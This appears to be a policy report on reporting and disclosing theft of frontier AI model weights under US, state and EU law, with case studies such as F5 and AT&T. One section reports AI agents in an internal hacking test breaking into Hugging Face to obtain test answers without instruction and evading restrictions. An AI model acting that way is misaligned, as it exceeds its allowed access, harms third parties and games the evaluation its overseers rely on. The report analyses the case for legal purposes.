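| APT3, Chinese | A FireEye blog post, June 2015 | Changed its emails, code and servers within a day, and continued |
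| FIN4, criminals seeking stock-market tips | A FireEye report, December 2014 | Apparently stopped altogether |
| APT10, Chinese | A report on its attacks through IT suppliers, April 2017 | Paused for about seven weeks, then returned |
| APT28, Russian | More than 20 reports in a year | Continued, with new tools |

FIN4 could choose another crime, but APT28 had a government waiting for its results. A state that wants a frontier model would probably behave more like APT28's sponsor. By the time of the Columbia study, most of the groups were also continuously replacing their tools, so each new exposure disrupted them less.

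These cases support the narrow claim that hackers read what people publish about them and react within hours or days. They don't show that all publicity harms an investigation equally. Essner found that the groups changed only the parts of their operations that Mandiant had disclosed, and not the tools and servers it had kept secret. So a lab that announced a theft without revealing how it recognises the thief would perhaps harm its investigation less than if it published a full technical report.

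Hackers also change their servers when nobody has exposed them. Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues (2025), in *Can IOCs Impose Cost?*, made the first large measurement of how attackers behave before and after indicators of compromise (IOCs) are published. IOCs are clues, such as internet addresses, website names and file fingerprints, that help defenders spot an attack. The researchers looked for IOCs from two leading security firms in a year of traffic records from government networks.

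About 248,000 indicators appeared in the traffic within 50 days of their publication. Of these, 81% appeared only before the firm published them, and the median last sighting was 27 days before publication. After a firm published an indicator, the chance of seeing it on any given day fell by 3.2 percentage points. Publication may not have caused even that fall, because activity had already been declining for weeks.

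The study is a limited guide to how spies behave. Nearly all the indicators were internet addresses from one of the two firms, which sent them to customers rather than publishing them, and only 16 were labelled as linked to espionage. Still, if spies change servers anything like this often, a lab that stays silent for six months to protect a list of addresses is mostly protecting addresses that nobody uses any more. The argument for silence is stronger when the secret is a hidden program that the intruder still relies on, or a government's source inside the foreign service.

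### How long silence is useful

An intruder who loses five footholds in one afternoon will know they have been detected, so the lab can no longer justify silence as a way of keeping them unaware. It may still have reason to withhold details that would help the intruder avoid the next search, or that would reveal how a government knew about the breach. If the expulsion seems to have missed something, as at OPM, the lab may want to watch for the intruder's return before it says much about its defences.

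The danger of tipping off the intruder also does not justify keeping the theft from the government. The FBI and the NSA helped OPM watch X1 for two months, and nothing in the accounts of the case suggests that X1 noticed them. A lab can report the theft through the channel it has set up with the FBI outside its own email. The risk grows as more people get the technical details, because somebody at another company may block the intruder's server without thinking and so alert the intruder. The lab and the FBI can reduce this risk by telling only a few people at first and asking them not to act on the details before an agreed date. If the intruder may also be inside a government network, the lab should ask the agency which channel is safe.

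The most worrying misuse of the argument is to justify silence with an investigation that never ends. A foreign intelligence officer may never be arrested, so a lab that wants to stay silent could keep saying truthfully that the investigation is continuing. OPM had expelled X1 by the end of May 2014, and the House committee later criticised it for not publicly disclosing that breach. An announcement might have put pressure on OPM to fix the logins before X2 took the fingerprints, although OPM could also have fixed them without one.

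A lab can guard against this by writing down, on the day it decides to stay quiet, what the silence is meant to protect and when it will lapse. The note might read "until the expulsion, or for three weeks, whichever comes first". Anyone who wants more time would have to name the foothold, suspect or source that an announcement would endanger. The lab also needs someone outside the security team to check that reason, since the team may be embarrassed by what happened. (Governments can have separate legal grounds for delay, which the US Justice Department used in 2025 when the network-equipment maker F5 was hacked.)

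The New York Times learned in October 2012 that Chinese hackers were in its network. It kept quiet and watched them while security experts prepared to expel them. It told its readers once the hackers were out, 97 days after the date Essner gives for the start of the case. The hackers, known as APT12, then paused briefly and changed their methods, but the newspaper had already finished watching them.

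## Reporting a theft to government: recipients, deadlines and confidentiality

A lab that keeps quiet in public while it hunts for an intruder can still report the theft to a government, and some laws require it to, though they differ considerably on what it must report. As of early December 2026, neither the main US federal law on reporting hacks nor any of the three state laws on frontier AI requires a lab to report stolen weights before somebody gets hurt. A European code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed requires a report within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. A US rule awaiting White House approval will probably require such a report within three days.

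That rule would put into effect the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (**CIRCIA**), which Congress passed in 2022. The federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share information about attacks but doesn't require them to report anything. California's SB 53 was the first state law on frontier AI. The European code explains how AI companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

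| | CIRCIA, as proposed | 2015 sharing law | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | None (voluntary) | Weight theft that causes death or injury, and three other kinds of incident | A serious incident, including theft of weights |
| Recipient | CISA | Federal agencies and other companies | California's Office of Emergency Services | The European AI Office |
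| Deadline | 72 hours, or 24 after a ransom payment | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Five days for weight theft, two to 15 for other incidents |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets and security information |
| What the recipient may do next | Warn other targets, but regulators can't use the report to punish the victim | Pass the information on, with limits on regulatory use | Send it to the governor, legislature or federal government, and publish anonymised summaries | Demand more information or changes, and share it abroad under a confidentiality agreement |

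### Seventy-two hours under CIRCIA

CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting deadline starts when a company reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). A company that pays a ransom has 24 hours from the payment to report it. The 24-hour deadline would probably apply to a lab that paid a thief not to publish its weights. The lab could not check that the thief had deleted them.

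"Reasonably believes" is a hard test to apply when the FBI has warned a lab of a theft but the lab has found nothing in its own logs. In the invented example earlier, the chance that the warning was right was still 74% after a weak search found nothing. A lab in that position could hardly claim that it didn't reasonably believe a theft had occurred. If a thorough search had lowered the chance to 29%, the lab would have a fair case for waiting. A lab could also delay the deadline by investigating slowly, since it needs evidence to form a reasonable belief.

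Congress left CISA to decide which companies the law covers. The rule CISA proposed in April 2024 would cover a company in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy or information technology, if it is too large to count as a small business or meets a test written for its sector (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). CISA didn't write a test for AI labs. But a company that sells software to thousands of businesses very probably belongs to the information technology sector, and software companies stop counting as small businesses once their annual revenue reaches the tens of millions of dollars. The proposed rule would therefore almost certainly cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

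CISA may drop the size test. Many participants at its town halls in June 2026 asked it to, and the agency didn't commit itself. Without the size test, a lab would have to report only if it met one of the tests for information technology companies. One of those covers companies that supply software or services to the federal government, so a lab with federal customers would still have to report, but other labs might not.

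The proposed rule has four tests for the incident itself, any one of which is enough: a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability; a serious effect on safety and resilience; a significant disruption of operations; or a significant compromise through a third party. Fein and colleagues note that the affected systems don't have to be critical infrastructure themselves. A theft of weights is a loss of confidentiality, and it's hard to see how a lab could call it insubstantial.

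The two cases from earlier are less clear. The hacker who read OpenAI's employee forum in 2023 caused a loss of confidentiality, but OpenAI could have argued that it wasn't substantial. When contractors used Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026, the weakness lay partly with Anthropic's suppliers, so the third-party test might apply. Anthropic could have argued that a borrowed key, cancelled within 90 minutes of discovery, was not a significant compromise. Some town hall participants had the opposite worry, that vague tests would lead companies to report everything and swamp CISA with low-value reports.

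Congress included protections in CIRCIA to encourage companies to report frankly. Reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and submitting one doesn't waive legal privilege, the company's right to keep communications with its lawyers confidential. Regulators can't base enforcement on a report's contents, though they can still act on the same facts if they learn them elsewhere. If a company fails to report, CISA may subpoena it, and regulators can use what it says in reply. A lab that has been careless is therefore better off reporting on time than waiting for CISA to ask.

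None of this is in force yet. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, set a new target of September 2026, and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The review can take up to 90 days, until 30 December. The rule was still there on 23 November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The government hasn't published the final text, and *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a note from the law firm Wiley, says it is unclear how much CISA changed the rule. Fein and colleagues expect the main requirements to stay much the same.

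For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. A lab can report voluntarily through a web form, which CISA revised in November to include a question about whether an insider was involved. Mascellino notes that a separate federal programme for critical infrastructure information can protect a voluntary report from disclosure.

### The 2015 law on sharing information

A lab's lawyers may object if it wants to tell other labs which servers an intruder used. Regular exchanges between competitors could raise antitrust questions, and a customer might sue over information in the logs. The 2015 law addresses both concerns by protecting companies from antitrust and other liability when they share information about cyber threats with the government or each other, provided they remove personal information first. The law also keeps the shared information out of public-records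 releases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), and limits how regulators can use it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

The law protects information about an intruder's addresses and programs more clearly than an account of what a stolen model can do. It covers **cyber threat indicators**, which are mostly technical signs of an attack but also include a description of the information an attacker copied. A lab could therefore tell an agency that its weights were stolen and be protected by the law. Downstream defenders most need the lab's tests of how well the model finds flaws in hospital software, but those tests are probably outside the definition.

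Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange such information. He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he told Roll Call that Congress should still update them, for instance to include distillation attacks (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

The law is in force as of 5 December 2026 but expires on 11 December, so a lab that found an intruder on 10 December might have one day to share information under its protections. Congress has let the law lapse twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026. During a lapse, companies can still share information, but the protections don't cover anything new they share.

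The House of Representatives' version of the annual defence bill would extend the law for ten years, but the Senate's would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, says he will support a long renewal only with an amendment to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, so the disagreement has little to do with hacking.

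It is unclear how much the gaps matter. In November, 35 business groups told Congress that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the law provides. Daniel said he hadn't seen "too much change", and as the head of a sharing group he would be among the first to notice one. But he also thought the law's uncertain status might be discouraging organisations that hadn't started sharing yet. A lab facing its first serious theft is more like those organisations than like a security company that has exchanged data daily for years. Also in November, experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, said that uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools, Bureaucracy Times reported.

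### Three states with one definition

California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold meant for the largest models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Only one of the four kinds of incident listed in the law concerns theft. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury".

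The condition about injury can delay a report or prevent one. Suppose a spy service steals a model in March and uses it in November to attack a hospital, and patients die. The 15-day period can't start before November, and it may never start, because the hospital's investigators would see the malicious program but have no easy way to tell which model was used to help write it. If the spy service uses the model only to read other countries' email, the lab never has to report the theft.

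The 24-hour rule may not fill the gap. If a critical safety incident is about to kill or seriously injure someone, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Read literally, though, the definition of a critical safety incident includes a theft only once it has injured somebody. The rule may therefore not cover a lab that learns a terrorist group has its stolen model and is about to use it, although a sensible lab would call the FBI anyway.

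Legislators chose this narrow version. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for members about to vote on the bill, lists the changes the bill's supporters accepted to meet objections. One change narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and another cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

There are reasons to leave theft out of a state law. California's emergency office can't trace a foreign spy, and the spy could also steal the report about the stolen weights. But the office doesn't need much detail. A report consists of the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the lab's internal use of a model. The office or the state's attorney general can then send the report to the federal government, after weighing the risks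 to trade secrets and national security.

The state's public-records law doesn't apply to reports of critical safety incidents. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies and leaves out anything that would harm a developer's security. The exemption might not cover a lab's voluntary report of a theft that looks harmless, because such a theft might not count as a critical safety incident. The lab might then have to rely on the general exemptions for trade secrets, which is a good reason to send a voluntary report to a federal agency instead.

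New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to an office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. All three states define a critical safety incident identically (Arnold and Llerena 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition, which included theft of weights that gave evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. The current definition doesn't cover a theft that hasn't hurt anyone, so New York's shorter deadline doesn't apply to one.

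Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, argue that states should require reports of model theft even when it has caused no harm. They also want agencies to have the power to adjust the definition of a reportable incident as they learn which incidents matter. Their best argument is that if a law covers only deaths and enormous damage, the government will usually hear of the incident from the news before the report arrives.

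### Europe's five days

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A quiet theft of weights has no such result on the day it happens, so the Act alone might not require a report any sooner than California's law does.

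The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign it promise an initial report within these times of learning that their model was involved:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

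The company updates its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then sends a final report within 60 days.

The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to keep trade secrets and other confidential information in reports private. It also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with non-EU countries that have agreed to protect it. Arnold and Llerena think the United States should seek such an agreement, because European officials may soon hold information that American agencies would want.

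Until CIRCIA's rule takes effect, an American lab that found a foreign spy service copying its weights might have no duty to tell the US government, even though it would have promised to tell the EU within five days. The lab would probably call the FBI first, because it would want help. But OpenAI didn't call the FBI about its hacker in 2023.

### Did anyone have to report the July 2026 incident?

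On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download, disclosed a serious breach of its systems and said an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. On 21 July OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. They were running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model in an internal test of hacking ability, and they had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers, apparently without anyone telling them to.

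In this case OpenAI's models carried out the intrusion, and nobody stole OpenAI's weights. The case is still a useful test of the reporting laws, because it was the sort of event the laws' supporters had in mind and lawyers had enough facts to apply the legal definitions to it.

Arnold and Llerena concluded that the three state laws arguably did not require a report. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and this incident had injured nobody and done limited financial damage. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

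They thought each of these conditions was open to dispute. The models had certainly evaded restrictions, but they may only have used every available means to complete their task, and the public accounts didn't show whether they had tried to hide the evasion. The test was meant to measure hacking skill, so it probably doesn't count as one designed to provoke deception. The catastrophic risk condition was the hardest to meet. The laws define this as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the break-in was far from either.

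A lab could take weeks to settle questions like these, and it would be judging its own conduct. A lab lawyer who wanted to avoid reporting could find a defensible argument on every point. Arnold and Llerena object that regulators need reports because they don't yet know the answers.

The duty to report was clearer under European law. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) judged in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, and OpenAI did tell the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

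CIRCIA would instead put the duty to report on the company whose systems were breached. Hugging Face would have had to report if it was large enough for the rule to cover, but OpenAI might not have had to. Hugging Face told the public about its breach five days before OpenAI publicly explained the cause. If both companies had to send a short notice to the same agency, the agency could match the two accounts without waiting for either to publish.

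### What Congress and federal agencies are preparing

Congress could replace this patchwork with one federal reporting duty, but that seems unlikely soon. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). A week later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance of action before the November elections was essentially gone, though a few senators were still trying.

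For a theft, the most important part of any federal bill will be its definition of a reportable incident. If Congress copies the states' wording, it will also copy their condition about death or injury. Lawmakers could instead use the definition Anthropic proposed in June, which starts with theft of model weights and comes from a company that would have to follow it.

Agencies can impose some duties without a new law. According to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026), federal rules due soon will require government contractors to report breaches within 72 hours. The rules concern sensitive but unclassified government information, so they would probably apply if an agency's files were stolen from a lab, but not necessarily if the lab's own weights were stolen. An executive order that President Trump signed in June also led CISA to set faster deadlines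 for patching software, but those bind only federal agencies.

### A short notice now and the full report later

A lab that has just found an intruder knows little about the breach and has little time to write a report, but an agency wants to hear early, while its help can still make a difference. The usual compromise is **staged reporting**, in which the lab sends a short notice at once and adds to it as it establishes the facts.

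Arnold and Llerena recommend reporting in stages where a full report would interfere with stopping the damage. All the mandatory regimes already allow this to some extent. When town hall participants complained that a 72-hour deadline was too short, CISA pointed out that its proposed rule lets companies send new information later. SB 53 lets a developer amend its report, and the European code has a fixed schedule for updates.

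The main risk of an early notice is that it will be wrong. In the first days after a theft, a lab may think it has lost only some source code and later discover that it lost the weights, or the reverse. An agency that acts on the mistake could warn the wrong people or relax too soon. The lab can reduce this risk by stating how sure it is of each fact and which logs it hasn't searched yet. Waiting until the lab is certain would be a greater mistake, since some intrusions take months to map.

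Companies have a stronger complaint about having to report the same incident to more than one government body. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, written for energy and water companies, describes a GAO panel that heard that one incident can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own definition and deadline. An AI lab could eventually face the same problem. If a thief took its weights along with an agency's files, and the stolen model later injured someone, the lab might owe reports to CISA, the agency, the AI Office and three states.

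As a hypothetical example, if each of the six recipients wanted a full report that took 40 hours to prepare, the reports would take 240 hours, including time from engineers who were also looking for the intruder's footholds. Six short notices at an hour each would take one lawyer less than a day. Most of the burden therefore comes from asking for too much detail too early, which regulators can fix while keeping deadlines short.

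Agencies could also accept each other's reports. CIRCIA excuses a company from reporting to CISA if it must send another federal agency substantially similar information on a similar timescale, and the two agencies have agreed to share it. But Fein and colleagues found that CISA didn't identify any existing requirement in its proposed rule that would qualify. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to the Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). California can let developers follow a federal rule instead of its own, but only if the federal rule's standards for critical safety incidents are at least as strict and the rule is meant to deal with catastrophic risk. CIRCIA may not qualify because it was written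 for ordinary hacks.

A useful first notice could fit on one page. It would include the time of discovery, the lab's best guess at what the intruder took, whether the intruder may still be in the lab's systems, and a person to contact on a channel the intruder can't monitor. It might also list a few of the intruder's network addresses, with a request not to block them before an agreed date.

The lab should save a detailed description of its defences for its full report. Some participants at CISA's town halls warned that a collection of reports describing companies' systems and unrepaired weaknesses would itself be a security risk. By the time the lab files its full report, it should have repaired the flaw that let the thief in, so the description will be less useful to another thief.

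## Delaying public disclosure on national-security grounds

After a lab reports a theft, the FBI may ask it to keep the news from the public for a few weeks. In the United States, the lab can usually refuse. The government can classify its own information and require secrecy from people who hold security clearances or have signed certain contracts, but it has no general power to forbid a company to announce that its property was stolen. It does have one formal procedure that lets a company announce a hack later than the law would otherwise require.

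### What officials can and can't classify

Classified information is information that the government has marked as secret because its release would damage national security. The rules are in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed. An official can classify something only if all of these conditions hold:

- the official has the authority to classify
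- the government owns the information, produced it, had somebody produce it, or controls it
- it concerns one of eight subjects, such as intelligence sources, foreign relations or weaknesses in important systems
- the official can describe the damage that its release could reasonably cause

The condition about ownership and control excludes most of what a lab knows about its own burglary. Suppose an engineer finds in the lab's logs that someone copied the weights to a server abroad. The government neither produced the logs nor controls them, so her discovery isn't classified, however much it matters to national security. Telling the FBI doesn't change that. The FBI can classify its own report of the conversation, but she still knows what she knew that morning and classification doesn't stop her repeating it. (Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act, which the order leaves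 in place, restricts weapon designs even if a private person works them out alone. Congress has passed nothing similar for AI models.)

Officials can classify what an agency learns on its own. If the NSA learned of the theft by reading a foreign officer's messages, they can classify the messages, the method of getting them and the conclusion about who ordered the theft. The lab could still announce that its weights were gone and publish a guess about the thief based on its own logs, but it could not repeat what it had learned about the thief in a classified briefing. An agency that gathers unclassified reports from several labs can also classify the collection if the reports together reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone.

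It is easy to confuse what a lab learned from the government with what it found itself. A security chief with a clearance may hear about a theft in an agency briefing and then confirm it in the lab's logs. If she wants to announce the theft, she will have to show that the announcement rests on the logs. This is easier if the lab keeps a dated record of what its engineers found, separate from anything an agency told the lab.

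Government contracts can further restrict what a lab discloses. A lab that builds a model for an agency is producing information for the government, so officials could classify details of that model's theft. The contract may also require the agency's approval before the lab makes a public statement. Contractors who reveal classified information can lose their access to it, and with that access the work that depends on it.

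The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the Patent Office order an inventor to keep an invention secret if an agency thinks publication would harm national security, even if the government has no stake in the invention. The orders last up to a year and are renewable. An order might cover a training method that a lab had tried to patent, but it wouldn't cover the news that somebody stole the method, because that news isn't an invention. The Act would not normally apply to labs that keep their methods as trade secrets.

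### The Attorney General's power to allow a delay

The formal procedure for delaying disclosure applies to companies that must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), most of them because their shares are publicly traded. When such a company decides that a hack is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, it has four business days to disclose it publicly on Form 8-K. The company may wait under Item 1.05(c) of the form if the Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and notifies the SEC in writing.

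| Period | Longest extension | What the Attorney General must find | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | A substantial risk to national security or public safety | 30 days |
| Second | 30 days | The risk continues | 60 days |
| Final | 60 days | Extraordinary circumstances and a continuing risk to national security | 120 days |
| Beyond that | Set by the SEC | Further delay is necessary, and the SEC agrees | No fixed limit |

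The risk has to come from the announcement. A theft of weights could be extremely dangerous and still not justify a day's delay, if announcing it would make nothing worse. The Department of Justice's *Material Cybersecurity Incident Delay Determinations* (2023), its guidelines for these decisions, observes that disclosure threatens security less often than the hack itself does. Companies can typically describe a hack in terms general enough to avoid the risk, and the rule already lets them leave out technical details that would hinder their response. The guidelines accept these grounds for delay:

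- the intruder used a technique with no well-known fix, and an announcement could lead to more attacks
- the hacked system holds sensitive government information, and publicity would expose it to further attack
- the company or the government is repairing a critical system, and the announcement would undermine the repair by revealing that someone has noticed the hack
- the announcement could reveal a confidential source or other secret information
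- the government is preparing an operation, such as seizing the hackers' servers or arresting them

A lab that learned of a theft only from the NSA would have a strong case for delay, since the guidelines treat the risk as higher when a company learns of a hack from an agency. A lab with an intruder still in its systems would have a case until it expelled the intruder. But if the intruder is gone, the lab has fixed the flaw, and all the evidence comes from its own logs, none of the grounds for delay applies. The lab would have to announce the theft within four business days, even if doing so was humiliating.

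A company applies for a delay through the FBI, directly or through another agency such as CISA. The Attorney General has to decide within the same four business days, so the guidelines urge companies to call before they finish working out whether the hack is material. The FBI checks its own records, consults other agencies and sends the request to the Justice Department with an assessment. The FBI can't reject a request itself, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *DOJ, FBI Issue Guidance on SEC Cyber Disclosure* (2023). A company that wants a second delay period should ask at least five business days before the first one ends.

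The department can also allow a company to hold back only some of the facts. Its example is a company that can safely publish when a hack happened but not what kind of hack it was. A lab might instead be able to publish the kind of hack but not the date. The date was the dangerous fact in the earlier example, where the NSA knew of a theft from an officer's message of 3 March. If the danger passes early, the department can end the delay, and the company then has four business days to file, as Mondaq's *Corp Fin issues new CDIs on delaying Form 8-Ks* explains.

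An agency can propose delaying public disclosure, but the guidelines require the company's agreement. The delay doesn't cover reports to CISA or other regulators.

The procedure applies only to labs with SEC disclosure duties. Google DeepMind is covered through its parent company, Alphabet. In September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and OpenAI had put off doing so, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A lab with no SEC duties can stay silent without any official finding that the silence is justified, as OpenAI did for more than a year after it was hacked in 2023.

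The SEC may rescind its disclosure rule, as an industry request on its *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* page asks it to do. The rule was still in force in April 2026, when financial trade groups described it in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). If the SEC rescinded it, the Attorney General would have no required disclosure to delay, and the written findings and time limits would also end.

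### F5 in 2025

F5 makes BIG-IP, equipment and software that directs and protects traffic to websites and other applications. More than 85% of the Fortune 500 use F5's products, according to *Cyber giant F5 Networks says government hackers had ‘long-term’ access*. F5's breach is a useful comparison for an AI lab because government hackers took files that could help them attack other people.

- **9 August:** F5 learned that the hackers had got into its systems.
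- **12 September:** The Justice Department determined that a delay was warranted.
- **15 October:** F5 disclosed the breach and released patches. On the same day CISA issued an emergency directive to federal agencies.
- **22 and 31 October:** These were the directive's deadlines for patching, the first for F5's core products and the second for the others.

The public waited 67 days to learn of the hack. F5 had no approval to delay disclosure for the first 34 days and may not have needed any, because the four-day limit starts when a company decides that a hack is material, not when it discovers the hack. F5's *Form 8-K* (2025) doesn't give the date of that decision. The dates would fit a single 30-day extension if disclosure had been due on 15 September. A rule that carefully limits delay can therefore still let the company control the timing of disclosure for the first month, though the SEC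 expects companies to judge materiality without unreasonable delay.

The hackers had taken parts of BIG-IP's source code, information about flaws that F5 was still fixing, and some customers' settings. CISA warned, in a directive quoted in FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), that the hackers could study the code to find more flaws and build attacks on them. None of the undisclosed flaws F5 knew of was critical, and it knew of no attacks using them. Two outside security firms found no sign that the hackers had tampered with F5's code.

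F5 has not explained why it was allowed to wait, and a spokesperson declined to say. CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor* attributed the delay to "ongoing law enforcement considerations". The delay may also have helped by giving F5 time to prepare patches, whether or not the department had that in mind. If F5 had announced the theft in August, other hackers would have known that BIG-IP had unfixed flaws, and the thieves would have known to exploit them quickly, while customers had no patches to install.

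But customers could have reduced their risk without the patches. The directive told organisations to check whether anyone on the internet could reach the pages that administrators use to control the equipment, and to close them off if so. That would have helped just as much in August, and F5 could have sent it as routine advice without mentioning a breach. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw no indication that the theft had affected customers' networks. This only weakly supports the delay, because the hackers had gone unnoticed inside F5 for over a year, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *F5 Security Incident*.

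On 15 October, CISA described the hackers as an "imminent threat" to federal networks. They had posed much the same threat on 9 August. Neither the directive nor F5's filing shows whether agencies got a confidential warning between those dates. Such a warning would have removed much of the risk of delaying public disclosure.

F5's filing blamed a state for the breach but didn't name it. A day later, Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter who blamed hackers backed by China. Even where officials can classify their view of who was responsible, they may not be able to keep it out of the news for long.

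### AT&T's two delays in 2024

AT&T had already used the procedure twice for one theft, in which hackers copied records of its customers' calls and texts, but not their contents, from an outside cloud provider. Its July 2024 filing gives the dates.

| | AT&T, 2024 | F5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Company learned of the theft | 19 April | 9 August |
| Justice Department approved delay | 9 May and 5 June | 12 September |
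| Company told the public | 12 July | 15 October |
| Time from discovery to disclosure | 84 days | 67 days |
| What the thieves took | Call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers, mostly from six months of 2022 | Source code, details of unfixed flaws and some customers' settings |
| What outsiders could do about it | Very little | Install patches and restrict access to the equipment |

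AT&T waited longer, but its delay is easier to defend. Customers can't change whom they called in 2022, so an earlier announcement would have given most of them little to act on. By July, AT&T understood that the authorities had caught at least one person. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that the FBI believed the thieves had its agents' call logs, and that it had hurried to protect informants whom the logs might expose. An announcement in May might have shown the thieves, or anyone buying from them, what to look for.

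Neither company's filing gives the department's reasons. Outsiders can check how long each delay lasted, but they have to guess whether it was necessary.

A theft of model weights would be irreversible, as the theft of the call records was. But each week of delay in disclosing it could leave software makers and hospitals less time to protect themselves, as it could have left F5's customers.

### The June 2026 order on advanced AI

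President Trump signed the main federal order on the security of frontier models on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after declining to sign a nearly identical draft. The draft would have given the government access to new models for 90 days before release, and the final version cut this to 30, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), required agencies to create two things by 1 August.

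One was a classified set of tests to measure how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework under which a lab can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government early access and help choose other trusted partners. The government must protect the models it receives with confidentiality, cybersecurity and nondisclosure terms, and with precautions against its own insiders. The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model.

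The order doesn't require anyone, including a lab whose weights are stolen, to report a theft. An agency that loses a model a lab has lent it has to report the loss only if the confidentiality terms require it. The order does state a policy of protecting American intellectual property from "theft by adversaries", and it directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

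The framework might contain such a duty, but the White House had not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials finished it by the deadline, and The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* reported that they were still working out with the companies how to disclose test results. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked for a public framework and an unclassified reply to their questions, with a classified annex if necessary, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. Advocates made a similar request on 9 September in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

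Officials have a decent reason to keep the tests secret, since the tests could show attackers how to measure and improve their own systems. That reason doesn't seem to justify withholding a sentence on whether labs must report stolen weights. Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, according to a source quoted in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), so a smaller lab may not know what the larger ones have agreed to.

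The tests could also limit what a lab says after a theft. The government produces the scores from its classified tests, so officials can classify them. They can share results with the lab, and *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, advises developers to consider the security clearances they will need to take part. Suppose the NSA finds that a model can break into a common type of hospital equipment, and a thief then takes the weights. The lab could announce the theft and publish its own test results, but it might not be able to tell hospitals what the NSA found. A lab that wants to warn people should therefore run its own tests and keep them separate from the government's.

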